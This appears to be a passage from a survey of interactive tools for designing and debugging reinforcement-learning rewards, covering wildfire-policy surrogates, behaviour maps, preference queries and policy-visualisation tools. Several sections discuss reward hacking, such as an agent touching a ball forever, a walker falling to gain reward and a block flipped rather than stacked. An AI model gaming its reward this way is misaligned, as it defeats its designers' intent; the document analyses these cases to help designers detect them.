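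### How accurate the stitched runs are

Theory gives a limit on the error. The bias in a policy's estimated value is at most C × α, where α measures how far away the nearest stored steps can be. C depends on the number of steps h and on L, which limits how much a difference between two forests can grow in one step:

C = LR × Σ (b = 0 to h − 1) Σ (j = 0 to h − b − 1) L^j.

Here LR limits how strongly the reward responds to a difference in the forest. For 100 steps, the double sum is about 910 if L = 0.9, 5,050 if L = 1, and 1.5 million if L = 1.1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when differences between forests shrink over time. It also assumes that the database covers all possible states, which McGregor and colleagues say is impossible for the wildfire problem, so evidence for the method has to come from tests.

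They filled the database with one 100-year run for each of 360 policies, all of which based suppression on the date and the weather at ignition. Each run took up to seven hours, so this could take 105 days on a single machine. They then chose three target policies and ran the full simulator 30 times for each. They measured error as the distance between the true and stitched median lines in MDPvis's fan charts, across 20 variables.

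The first target was another policy based on weather and date. Every method reproduced its median well, including a baseline that picked whole runs from the database at random, so this comparison is a weak test of stitching. The second target policy suppressed every fire in the top half of the map and let the others burn. MFMC's error on this policy did not fall as the database grew, whereas MFMCi's fell rapidly. The version of MFMCi with the weather bias needed about 40,000 stored steps to match the version without it.

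The third target suppressed fires once 30% of the landscape had high fuel. In practice, it let fires burn for seven years and suppressed them from then on. The biased version had an advantage here because it rejects mismatched actions and so jumps to an old run that suppressed fires consistently. McGregor and colleagues still generally prefer the unbiased database.

These results are encouraging for users who read the middle of a fan chart. However, they cover only one policy of each kind, and nobody scored the outer bands, which users need to check whether a policy risks a rare catastrophe.

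### Searching fourteen thresholds with SMAC

Once a policy can be scored with little computation, the remaining problem is to find a good one. The 2017 wildfire policy is a decision tree that a forester can read. The top branch depends on whether rain or snow will probably end the fire within eight days. Lower branches depend on the number of high-fuel pixels, the dryness of the fuel when the fire starts, and how close the date is to either end of the fire season. The eight-day cut-off is fixed, but the next three levels have 2, 4 and 8 thresholds, which leaves 14 numbers to choose. Trying every combination of ten values for each would mean scoring 100 trillion policies.

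Methods that improve a policy by following a gradient don't suit such a tree, because a small change to a threshold often alters no decision, and then a slightly larger one flips a decision completely. McGregor and colleagues used SMAC, a general-purpose optimiser that needs only a score for each policy it tries. They used the average return of 30 stitched runs as the score.

SMAC fits a random forest, here a set of ten regression trees, to the scores it has collected. Each tree groups policies with similar thresholds and scores. To predict the score of an untested policy, SMAC finds its group in each tree and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in those groups.

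It then works out how much the policy could be expected to improve on the best score so far, fmax. The expected improvement is

EI = σ × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (μ − fmax)/σ,

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best score so far is 100. A policy with a predicted score of 98 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of less than 0.01. A policy with a predicted score of 95 and a standard deviation of 10 has one of about 2. SMAC would rather test the second policy, because it has a much better chance of beating 100 by a wide margin. In fact SMAC uses the expected square of the improvement, which favours uncertain policies even more.

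In each round, SMAC generates 10,000 random policies and ten more by searching near the best ones already known. It tests the five most promising and five chosen at random, adds the results to its records, and rebuilds the random forest. The random choices keep the search from settling on one region too soon.

This procedure does not depend on the shape of a particular reward, so a user can edit the reward and run it again. The computation needed to rebuild the random forest grows only roughly as n log n, where n is the number of tested policies, compared with n³ for the Gaussian processes that many similar optimisers use.

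### Four interest groups and their forests

McGregor and colleagues defined five reward components for a part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon. Firefighting costs rise with a fire's size and duration. Timber revenue depends on the volume harvested. The ecology component penalises the squared distance from an official vegetation target. The recreation component does the same for a landscape that hikers prefer, with old, widely spaced ponderosa pines. The air quality component subtracts reward for each smoky day.

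They combined these components into four reward functions as rough stand-ins for different interests, as McGregor and colleagues set out:

| Reward function | Firefighting costs | Timber | Ecology | Air quality | Recreation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Politics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Home owners | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Timber | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

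"Politics" represents a decision maker who doesn't have to pay for firefighting. The composite is an unweighted sum, so each component's influence depends on its units. Measuring timber in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would multiply its influence by a thousand.

The best policy for home owners suppressed about 80% of fires. Suppression reduces smoke, but an occasional small fire improves recreation because it clears the undergrowth and leaves the old pines standing. The best policies for politics, timber and the composite let most fires burn. Burning raised the politics reward by bringing the overgrown forest closer to its ecological target, and the timber reward by increasing harvests.

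McGregor and colleagues conclude that the interests of politicians and timber companies largely coincide, but their result doesn't support so broad a claim. The timber policy depends on the harvest rule for federal land, under which big fires can raise the permitted harvest. If that rule changed, the timber reward might favour suppressing fires while the ecology component still favoured letting them burn. Rewards that produce the same behaviour can therefore produce quite different behaviour after an edit.

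### Why the winning policy looks better than it is

McGregor and colleagues then ran each of the four policies at least 50 times in the full simulator. The stitched runs had overestimated the return of all four. The researchers expected this, because a search over noisy scores tends to select policies whose scores are too high by chance.

For example, suppose every policy has a true value of 100, and the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 20. An average over 30 runs then has a standard error of 20/√30, or about 3.7. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 100 such averages will be about 109, and the highest of 1,000 about 112. Searching more policies therefore increases the overestimate without finding a better policy.

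More runs per policy would reduce this luck but wouldn't remove errors in the stitching. A policy may score well because the fuel is in places where the seven summary measures can't capture the danger. This resembles reward hacking, except that the search exploits a mistake in the surrogate rather than in the reward. Runs in the full simulator that weren't used to select the policy give an unbiased estimate in both cases.

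All four stitched estimates fell within the interquartile range (the middle half) of the full simulator's returns. McGregor and colleagues take this to confirm that the estimates are accurate. The test is loose, because the interquartile range describes how much single runs vary, while each estimate is supposed to match their average. With 50 normally distributed returns, an estimate could be nearly five standard errors from the average and still pass.

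McGregor and colleagues also used the full simulator to compare each optimised policy with the others and with the two extremes of suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn. Only the home-owner policy was clearly better than the alternatives under the reward it was optimised for. For the other three rewards, 50 runs were too few to tell which policy was best. If a user edits one of those rewards and sees a slightly different policy, the difference may be noise.

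### Running time and actual users

McGregor and colleagues say the system runs at "interactive speeds" and the surrogate is orders of magnitude faster than the simulator. Neither 2017 paper reports how many seconds a stitched run or a complete optimisation took. Looking up stored steps is plausibly far quicker than a seven-hour simulation, but the difference between a ten-second and a ten-minute wait matters a good deal in an interactive tool.

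There is no report of stakeholders using the system. McGregor and colleagues write that their forestry partners "plan to apply" the surrogate to policy analysis. The public MDPvis page lists a wildfire simulator built on MFMCi, but lists an optimiser only with a separate wildfire simulator. The researchers wrote the four rewards themselves, and MDPvis was not intended for home owners. The hope that opposing groups might explore each other's rewards and reach a consensus remains untested.

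### One policy for a whole range of weights

Another way to avoid waiting is to finish the optimisation before the user arrives. A weight-conditioned policy is a single neural network that receives the reward weights as an input along with the state. Before each training run, the program draws a set of weights at random from a chosen range and uses them to calculate the reward. If the network estimates Q-values, the target for each one is

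w1r1 + … + wdrd + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, w),

where w stands for the whole set of weights. The program can store the reward components separately and later recombine them with other weights, so that one simulated step provides training for many rewards.

When the user moves a slider, the tool passes the new weights to the network and simulates the resulting behaviour without further training. This makes it practical to compute hundreds of behaviours for a display such as the behaviour map in Interactive Reward Tuning, a tool for choosing reward weights by eye.

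However, the network may be wrong where accuracy matters most to a designer, near break-even points where completely different behaviours earn almost the same return. Suppose a program trains a network on the slippery floor with touch bonuses drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1.2. The optimal policy switches from scoring to touching at 0.857, but suppose the network switches at 0.90. This error lowers its average return over the whole range by only about 0.013, out of roughly 9.4, so training does very little to correct it. Yet a user who sets the bonus at 0.88 will see an agent that scores, although the optimal policy for that reward stands by the ball forever.

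Weights outside the training range are worse. If training covers only bonuses from 0.5 to 0.85, going for goal is always optimal, so the network never needs to learn anything else. If a user then sets the bonus to 1.5, the display would probably still show the agent scoring. The reward would look fine even though it is badly misspecified, since touching is now worth 15 and scoring 8.57. The network produces an output for any number, without warning the user that it has never trained on anything similar.

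A tool can limit its sliders to the training range. It can also rescale the weights first, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the scoring example with a bonus of 0.88, the tool can also quickly check the network's policy by giving the network a different bonus, say 1.2, and scoring the resulting behaviour at 0.88. The agent then touches the ball and earns 8.8, which is more than 8.57 and reveals the mistake. If the network has never learned to touch the ball under any weights, this check can't help, and only a new optimisation from scratch would find that policy.

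### Speed, error and permitted edits

| | Value iteration | Stitched runs with SMAC | Weight-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the first edit | Listing all states and probabilities | Up to 2,520 hours of simulation for the wildfire database | Training across the whole range of weights |
| Work after a reward edit | More sweeps, quick for small models | A new search over cheap runs; no published running time | No training, only new rollouts |
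| Main errors | Stopping too early | Poor matches, noise and inflated estimates | Misplaced switches, unreliable answers outside the range |
| Reward edits allowed | Any | Any that the program can calculate from the stored data | New weights within the range |
| Edits to the dynamics | Any | Only with a new database | Only if training also varied the dynamics |

A forester might want to change the dynamics, for example to find the best policy if firefighting became more effective. In a small model, value iteration could find it after a change to a few probabilities. The stitched runs can't be used for this, because every stored fire reflects the old effectiveness. A weight-conditioned policy has the same problem unless effectiveness was one of its inputs during training.

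A weight-conditioned policy also saves no time on simulation. With the full wildfire simulator, a new policy would be ready at once, but its first 100-year rollout could still take seven hours. Designers can combine the methods, for instance by training a weight-conditioned policy on a surrogate and using it to explore. Once they settle on weights, they should optimise from scratch for those weights and slightly different ones, then check the results in the full simulator.

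## Choosing reward weights from a map of behaviours

A designer can change a reward weight and watch the result. With a weight-conditioned policy, the designer can also generate a few hundred rollouts with different weights, find the ones that look right, and look up the weights that produced them. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for doing this.

The map of behaviours was intended as an alternative to pairwise comparison, a common way of learning which reward someone prefers. A program shows two rollouts, the person picks the better one, and the program adjusts its estimate of the weights. The person has little control over what to look at next, sees no other behaviours for context, and may have to keep judging pairs in which neither rollout is good.

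### From weights to a map

The tool works with rewards that are weighted sums of components, in these steps:

1. The program trains one policy on weights drawn at random from a starting distribution.
2. It draws a batch of weights and simulates a rollout for each.
3. It measures how similar the rollouts are and plots them as points, with similar rollouts close together. This plot is the behaviour map.
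4. The user drags across a group of points, which is known as brushing. The tool shows the weights behind the group, sample videos, and charts of the states, actions and rewards over time.
5. The user narrows the distribution of weights to a promising region, and the program repeats steps 2 to 4.
6. Once the user has settled on weights, the program trains the policy further on those weights alone.

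Step 1 requires the most computation. Like *Interactive Reward Tuning*, *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses such a policy, but for agents that collaborate with people, who can change an agent's behaviour by adjusting its reward weights by hand.

To compare rollouts, the program uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches up two sequences while letting either one pause. If d(i, j) is the difference between step i of one rollout and step j of the other, the smallest total difference up to that point is

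D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)].

Two walking robots that make the same movement half a second apart therefore count as similar. Sometimes, though, a delay changes the return. On the slippery floor of the football example, an agent that doesn't slip is 2, 1 and then 0 moves from the goal, while an agent that slips once is 2, 2, 1 and then 0 moves away. DTW matches the first agent's 2 with both of the second agent's 2s, so the distance between the runs is zero, although their returns are 9 and 8.1.

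The program then uses t-SNE, a standard method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions. It converts the distances between rollouts into probabilities pij, which are high for close neighbours, and computes similar probabilities qij from the positions on the map. It moves the points around to make

Σ pij log(pij / qij)

as small as possible. Each term is multiplied by pij, so separating two close neighbours is costly, while the exact distance between two very different rollouts hardly matters. A wide gap between two clusters doesn't show that their behaviours are especially different, and a large cluster isn't necessarily more varied than a small one.

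Other mapping methods make different compromises. *AutoManifold* (2026), a system in which language-model agents design mapping algorithms, has users choose which structure to preserve. It measures local structure by trustworthiness, which falls when unrelated points become neighbours on the map, and continuity, which falls when true neighbours are separated. It measures global structure by comparing distances on the map with the original distances. In reward tuning, low trustworthiness would probably be the most harmful, because a user who selected a good cluster would also select the weights of unrelated behaviours. Shi and colleagues don't report any of these measures for their maps.

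A behaviour can also be missing from the map. If 1% of the possible weights produce it, 200 random samples have a 13% chance of containing no example.

### Reading the weights of a cluster

The weights of the brushed rollouts appear on a parallel coordinates plot like the one in PMC-VIS, but with one axis for each weight, running from 0 to 1. The behaviour depends on a weight if the lines bunch together on its axis, but the weight may not matter much if they spread over the whole axis.

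The plot can also show how close a reward is to a break-even point. Suppose a designer samples touch bonuses between 0.5 and 1.2 on the slippery floor. With an accurate policy, the map has one cluster of agents that score, with bonuses below about 0.857, and another of agents that stand by the ball, with bonuses above it. A designer who wants goals can then choose 0.65, which is well below the switching point.

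A designer who averages the weights of a good cluster needs to simulate the result before accepting it, because a cluster usually contains several policies that look alike, and the average of their weights might produce different behaviour. Averaging is safe if every rollout in the cluster comes from the same optimal policy. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its component totals, so a policy that beats every alternative under two sets of weights also beats them under any average of the two.

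### A walker learns the splits

Shi and colleagues demonstrate the tool on Walker2D, a simulated pair of legs with a torso. The task is to do the splits, and the reward has four components. Here h is the height of the torso and φ is its tilt.

| Component | Formula | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Thighs apart | Angle between the thighs | 0.2 |
| Close to the ground | 1 − (h − 0.4 sin φ) | 0.4 |
| Legs straight | Minus the average bend of the two legs | 0.3 |
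| Torso upright | Minus the size of φ | 0.2 |

The map has two clusters. The user brushes the larger one first and finds high weights on straight legs and an upright torso. In the video, the walker keeps its body straight and falls. The narrow bands in the time charts mean that the rollouts in the cluster are nearly identical, so the user can dismiss them all after watching a few.

The second cluster puts more weight on spreading the thighs and getting close to the ground. Its walkers attempt the splits with mixed results, and the bands are wider. Some walkers tip over at the end and finish with the torso on the ground, while others bend their legs. The user can find these failures without watching every video, because the torso's height drops to nearly zero when a walker tips over, and the leg angles move away from zero when it bends its legs. The user filters out both kinds, checks the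 few remaining rollouts one by one, and arrives at the final weights.

Some of the walkers may fall because falling can increase their reward under these formulas. If the torso tips a quarter turn in one direction, sin φ rises from 0 to 1, which adds 0.4 to the ground component, plus any height the torso loses. The tilt also lowers the torso component by 1.57. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1 on these components, the walker gains at least 0.16 per step and loses 0.157, so falling increases the reward if the other two components don't change. With the final weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.314, and a fall increases the reward only if it also lowers the torso by more than about 0.39. The user never has to do this calculation, but may choose weights that still reward a fall under slightly different conditions.

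The walker is a single worked example by the people who built the tool. They don't report how long the search took, or whether adjusting the four weights by hand would have taken longer.

### Fifteen choices by a simulated user

For the measurements, Shi and colleagues replaced the walker with 200 random points on a plane and the user with a program. One randomly chosen point was the target. The utility of each point was 1 minus its normalised distance from the target, so a perfect search would score 1.

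With the map method, the simulated user compared the average utility of two clusters, picked one, split it into two smaller clusters, and continued until one point was left. The researchers compared this with three other kinds of query. In pairwise comparison, the user compared the winner of each pair with a new point in the next round. In ranking, the user inserted each new point into an ordered list. In clustering, the user picked the best point and grouped the rest by quality.

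They also tried two models of human error. The noisy user can't reliably tell options apart when their values are close. The Boltzmann user picks an option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is its value and β is the user's level of rationality, so better options are more likely but never certain to win. The average utilities after about 15 queries were:

| Kind of query | Noisy user | Boltzmann user |
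|---|---|---|
| Choosing clusters on the map | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| Clustering by quality | 0.934 | 0.919 |

The advantage over pairwise comparison is larger than it looks. The remaining distance from the target was about a third smaller for the noisy user (0.046 instead of 0.071) and about 70% smaller for the Boltzmann user.

However, pairwise comparison was a weak baseline here. Making 15 faultless comparisons, each between the best point so far and a new random one, is equivalent to picking the best of 16 random points. If utility is measured relative to the diagonal of a square, this would score about 0.9, close to the 0.904 and 0.929 in the table.

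The bigger problem is that the simulation assumes neighbours on the map are always about equally good. It uses a plane without DTW, t-SNE or videos, where a point's coordinates are its features and its distance from the target determines its utility. On a real map, neighbours move alike but may not be equally good. For example, two walkers might have nearly identical trajectories until one of them topples in the last few steps.

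The simulated user's rule would also have been risky in the walker example. The second cluster contained both good splits and falls, so its average might have been no better than that of a cluster with no good behaviour. The user in the demonstration chose the second cluster because some of its rollouts were promising.

Judging two whole clusters counts as one query, as does judging two rollouts, but the clusters can take more time. If a person watches three videos from each cluster, 15 queries could take 90 videos, while 15 pairwise comparisons of rollouts show only 16 different ones. The charts might save some of this time, but the evaluation had no human participants, so it couldn't measure this. Shi and colleagues warn that users without experience in visual analysis would need training, which could take longer than the comparisons the tool replaces.

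*Interactive Visual Analytics for Reward Function Setting of Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool, with soccer games as its case study. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) groups that work with visualisations of what agents do, rather than of how training updates their policies.

### Asking about rewards while solving the problem

Interactive value iteration is for people who can rank rewards but can't put numbers on them. Weng and Zanuttini proposed it in 2013, and *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* improves it. The program sets the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1, and starts value iteration with the values in between unknown. Instead of a single value, each action gets a list of how many of each reward it is expected to earn, after discounting.

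To compare two actions, the program checks whether one earns at least as many of the best reward, at least as many of the best two rewards together, and so on down the ranking. If so, that action is preferred whatever the rewards' numerical values. If not, the program uses linear programming to check whether the user's earlier answers determine which action is better. It queries the user only if both checks fail, with a question such as "r1 + r3 ≥ 2r2?", meaning "is receiving r1 and r3 at least as good as receiving r2 twice?" Each answer rules out some reward functions.

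In the football example on a dry floor, suppose the designer knows only that a goal is better than a touch and a touch is better than nothing. In the first sweep, the program chooses touching without asking the designer, because the calculation does not yet reach the goal. In the second, it asks the designer to choose between 1.9 touches and 0.9 of a goal. If the designer prefers the goal, the third sweep compares touching the ball once before setting off, which earns one touch and 0.81 of a goal, with leaving at once, which earns 0.9 of a goal. A designer who prefers to leave at once has implied that a touch is worth less than 9% of a goal. This threshold equals the break-even bonus of 0.9 when a goal is worth 10, so no further comparisons are needed.

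The questions are therefore precise where a behaviour map may be blurred, but the designer answers them without seeing how an agent behaves. A designer who thinks a touch is worth a tenth of a goal, which sounds modest, will get an agent that stands by the ball forever. The designer would easily notice this behaviour on a map.

The original method also asks many questions. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes three changes. The program waits until it has the counts for every action before asking, since it need not ask which of two actions is better if a third beats both. It then asks the most informative question first. One way to find that question is to draw 5,000 reward functions that fit the answers so far and choose the question that splits them most evenly. Finally, the program allows small mistakes in the early sweeps, when the counts are still rough.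 The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs for two problems: allocating servers, and prompting a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands.

| Version | Servers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Waiting for all actions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also ordering the questions | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Also tolerating early mistakes | 66.3 | 71.2 |

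In tests on random MDPs, the improved version asked hardly any more questions when states were added, but it asked more when reward levels were added. Sixty-odd questions may be tolerable for an important problem, but people may struggle to answer them consistently, since many involve fractions of several rewards at once. The experiments used randomly generated rewards and, as far as reported, no human participants.

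### Steering the training toward a preferred policy

A third option is to ask for preferences while the policies are still training. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, starts with a population of policies trained on evenly spaced weights. In each round, the user sees the totals that the best policies earn on each objective and picks a favourite. The program then continues only with policies that do at least nearly as well as the favourite on every objective. If the favourite earns z on an objective, the lower limit is

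z − δ√|z|,

where δ controls how much slack there is. With δ = 0.5, a favourite that earns 100 and 25 sets the limits at 95 and 22.5. A policy that earns 140 and 20 drops out, even though the user might have liked the trade.

The limits save training time by ignoring regions the user doesn't want, but they also remove policies that might have led somewhere better. Zeng compared the method with PGMORL, the non-interactive algorithm it extends, on two standard tasks. An artificial user always picked the policy closest to a fixed target. Each method had five runs for each target, and a limited number of training steps to reach it:

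| Task and target | Runs that succeeded with the user's choices | Runs that succeeded without them |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Mountain Car, mainly speed | 5 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, mainly fuel | 5 | 3 |
| Half Cheetah, balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Half Cheetah, mainly speed | 1 | 4 |
| Half Cheetah, mainly low effort | 5 | 1 |

In Half Cheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, the interactive method often got stuck. The artificial user kept picking the same policy, so the limits stayed where they were, and training did not find anything better. In one run, no policy met the limits, which left the population empty. Zeng points out that a person might have noticed and picked something else, though a person might also have got tired of choosing. Five runs per target are too few to show when user guidance helps, but the results show that it can make the search worse.

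Zeng's users choose between totals, so, like people who answer questions about rewards, they can't see how the agent earned them. A cheetah with a high total for speed might be running or sliding along on its back.

### Behaviours that no weights can produce

Some behaviours never appear on a behaviour map, however many weights the program samples. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two components. Many people would prefer the balanced policy, but no non-negative weights make it the best. With equal weights of 0.5, it scores 4 and the other two score 5. Any other weights favour one of the extremes even more. Zeng notes this limitation of weighted sums, which applies wherever the set of best trade-offs curves inward. One remedy is the Chebyshev method, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10)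 and equal weights, the method picks the balanced policy because it falls short by at most 6 on either component, while each of the others falls short by 10 on one.

A missing component is harder to fix, because changing the weights can't supply it. In DeepMind's Lego example, the agent earned its reward for height by turning the red block over instead of stacking it on the blue one. Raising the weight on height from 1 to 10 would multiply the reward for both behaviours by ten, so the agent would still turn the block over, which is easier. The designer has to add a component that distinguishes the two behaviours, such as a reward for the red block resting on the blue one.

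The walker's reward has a similar gap, since none of its four components measures how hard the walker hits the floor. In some rollouts on the map, the walker might land gently by chance, and a user who cares about the robot's joints could select one. But the final training step optimises the weighted sum, not the selected rollout. If the walker earns the reward sooner by dropping into position than by lowering itself gently, further training will favour hard landings. Filters have the same weakness, because they can remove bad rollouts from the screen but don't change the reward.

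If a designer searches the whole map and finds nothing acceptable, the reward may be missing a component, the sampling may have missed a small region of weights, or the weight-conditioned policy may perform poorly there. The designer can narrow down the cause by producing one example of the desired behaviour, for instance by controlling the agent by hand. The program calculates the example's total for each component and uses linear programming to look for non-negative weights, not all zero, under which the example scores at least as well as every rollout on the map. If such weights exist, they are worth trying. If not, adjusting the weights can't make the example optimal, and the designer needs a new component or a different way of combining the existing ones.

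## Inspecting the behaviour of trained neural policies

When a designer chooses reward weights and trains an agent, the agent's policy is usually a neural network, which people can't read the way the foresters read their policy's coefficients. The designer has to infer the network's rule from the states the agent visits, the actions it takes, the rewards it earns and the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce for each input.

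Testers also have less control over a policy's inputs than over an image classifier's, which can be any picture. They choose only the starting state, and every later state depends on what the policy does, as Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) point out in *VISITOR*. Researchers have built few visual tools for this problem. Visual analysis is the least studied way of explaining policies in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lists only ten such works, including MDPvis.

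### A map of states beside a reward timeline

VISITOR draws a map on which each point is one moment in a run. Lines join consecutive moments, so a run becomes a path, whereas on a behaviour map for tuning weights a whole run is a single point. The program positions the points with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and puts all agents on the same map so that users can compare their paths. The map has four layers:

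- *State space* colours the points by reward, action or predicted value. The program proposes clusters of similar states that occur close together in time, and the user can name them.
- *Decision points* merges nearly identical states, bundles the paths between them, and highlights the places where paths split or join. This shows where two policies start to behave differently.
- *Activations* adds a second map, built from the network's activations, and connects each state to its counterpart there. If states that look different lie together on the second map, the network may not yet distinguish them.
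- *Transitions* plots steps instead of states. It uses the change from one state to the next, plus the action, so similar moves made in different places can end up together.

A timeline next to the map plots either the reward at each step, the total so far, or the total still to come. Selecting part of the timeline highlights the matching states on the map. The user can also plot the network's prediction of future reward. A large gap between this prediction and the reward the agent then received suggests that the agent needs more training in those states. For any step, VISITOR shows a picture of the game, the probability of each action, and the parts of the input that most influenced the choice.

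### What eight experts noticed

Metz and colleagues tested VISITOR with eight experts in two rounds, using three Atari games. The six experts in the first round relied on the timeline and the pictures. They often neglected the map, which they found hard to interpret. The researchers then added more layers, including decision points, and a list for comparing agents. Two of the original experts and two newcomers tried the new version. Not everyone completed every task:

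| Game | What there was to notice | Experts who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Critical events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | Narrow misses caused by an imprecise last move | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | Always taking the most probable action would prevent some misses | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | Refilling oxygen is the critical skill | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | The player has to collect divers before refilling | 2 of 5 |
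| Ms. Pac-Man | The reward stagnates, and why | 6 of 6 |

The finding about narrow misses is useful because they can be remedied without changing the reward or training the agent further. The Breakout agent sampled its moves according to their probabilities. An agent that samples this way and gives the right move a probability of 0.95 at each step still makes at least one wrong move in its last three steps about 14% of the time.

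The Seaquest result is less encouraging because three of the five experts missed the rule about divers, even though the agent's failure to master that rule was holding back its training. The views show what an agent did but not the rules of the game, so the experts needed outside knowledge, as the foresters did with their harvest cap.

*Complex Cognition* (2026) analyses 230 papers on visual analytics and finds that evaluation is often their weakest part, because many rely on descriptions and interviews. Metz and colleagues did better by counting what people noticed. But they had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the experts would have noticed the same things from a video and an ordinary reward curve. The experts' average rating of VISITOR for comparing agents rose from 4.4 to 6.0 out of 7 after the redesign, but only two people rated the redesigned version.

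### Prediction errors and reward components

Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) built Vizarel, which they describe in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, to help researchers debug the learning algorithm as well as the policy. Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Vizarel plots the buffer as a map and draws a larger point where the temporal-difference (TD) error is larger. For a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, this error is

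δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the network's current estimate of a state's value. If the network values standing one move from the goal at 6, and the agent then scores 10 and the run ends, the error is 4. The user can hover over a point to see a picture of the state, or select it to see how the error changes over the whole run.

Deshpande and colleagues give the example of inspecting a simulated running cheetah whose TD errors vary widely. They suspect that the network overestimates values, and suggest switching to an algorithm less prone to this. They don't report trying the switch, and there is no user study.

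TD errors measure how well an agent predicts its reward, so they can be zero even when the reward is badly designed. Suppose an agent receives a bonus b at every step for touching the ball, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it touches the ball forever and correctly values this at 10b, its TD error is b + 0.9 × 10b − 10b = 0 for any b. The TD chart for the vibrating football agent could therefore show no errors.

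Vizarel can also plot each reward component separately beside the states and actions. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that this could help designers write rewards that are "immune to reward hacking", but this claim is too strong. The plot can show that all of an agent's reward comes from touches only after someone has trained such an agent, and the designer still has to recognise this as a problem.

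### Checks before training and comparisons afterwards

Some faults are easier to catch before a policy is trained. *A Comprehensive Workflow for Effective Imitation and Reinforcement Learning with Visual Analytics* (Metz, Schlegel and colleagues, 2022) presents RIVA, a tool that starts with an agent that acts at random. The user steps through the agent's runs and checks the observations, actions and rewards for values outside their declared limits. In a project on schools of fish, the team used RIVA's views to spot runs that ended too early.

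The random agent also shows whether a learner is likely to come across any reward. If reaching the goal takes ten correct moves in a row with four options each time, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. This check can reveal that a reward is too rare, but not that it is misleading. The football reward would pass easily, because a random agent next to the ball often touches it.

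After training, designers often compare runs by their reward curves. Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) warn in *ReLVis* that these curves aren't comparable if the runs used different reward functions. Their tool draws each training episode as a "squiggle", a small picture of the path its states trace in two dimensions. Similar squiggles suggest similar behaviour. For a pendulum that has to balance upright, the squiggles and videos revealed three successful strategies: swinging once, swinging twice, and staying upright when it started there.

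Saldanha and colleagues also compared two rewards for Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. One reward was given only at the goal, and the other was based on height. The car trained with the goal reward learned to reverse up the neighbouring hill to build momentum, while the car trained with the height reward mostly pushed forward and reached the goal later. A designer might well have expected the height reward to work better, since it gives the car feedback at every step.

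### When the reward rises and the task fails

Suppose a designer trains the football agent on a dry floor. At first the agent mixes touches with aimless movements. As it learns to touch the ball at every step, its return climbs and then levels off, but it never scores. At least three faults could have produced this result:

| Fault | Touch bonus in the formula | Reward logged for one touch | Return from touching forever | Return from a scripted run to the goal |
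|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | 0.25 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Misspecified reward | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Poor exploration | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

In every case, the plot of reward components looks much the same, since touches supply all the reward, and the TD errors may be close to zero. The designer therefore has to bring in something the agent didn't produce.

The designer can find a coding error by touching the ball once by hand and comparing the logged reward with the formula. If the two match, the designer can write a short script that walks to the goal and score it with the same reward. RIVA allows hand-written agents like this in its setup view. If the script receives less reward than the trained agent, the reward favours touching the ball, and if it receives more, the learning algorithm missed a better policy.

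The runs have to be long enough for this comparison. With a bonus of 0.95, the agent needs 28 touches before its return passes 9. A designer who compared only the first 20 steps would blame the learning algorithm for a fault in the reward.

If the script outperforms the trained agent, the states the agent visited early in training help to explain why. An agent that never came near the goal needs better exploration. If it reached the goal several times and then stopped going there, the designer should check the values it predicted for those states. A replay buffer saved late in training may be missing these early visits, because buffers usually discard their oldest steps. A map of the visited states also has no points for states the agent never reached, but plotting the scripted run on the same map would show which of them the script visited.

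The same test would clarify the Mountain Car result. The squiggles and action charts show that the height reward led to worse driving, but not whether the reward or the learning algorithm caused this. Saldanha and colleagues could have used the height reward to rescore the successful runs of the car trained on the goal reward. If those runs scored higher than the height-trained car's runs, the learning algorithm had failed. Otherwise the height reward itself probably favoured the worse driving.

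Users make most of these repairs outside the tools. In VISITOR, Vizarel and ReLVis, they can change the colours, filters, selections and layout, but to change the reward they have to edit the code and train again. RIVA also lets them choose training settings, save versions of the environment and keep particular states as test cases for later agents. Unlike MDPvis, none of the four lets users edit a reward and re-optimise directly. The published evaluations also didn't test whether people could find a deliberately misspecified reward.

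### Finding the moments worth watching

A trained agent can produce thousands of steps, but only a few of them may be informative. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which plays clips that match a user's description of behaviour. It translates the description into temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order of events. For example, the designer of a football-playing agent might ask for clips in which the agent touches the ball and later moves away from the goal.

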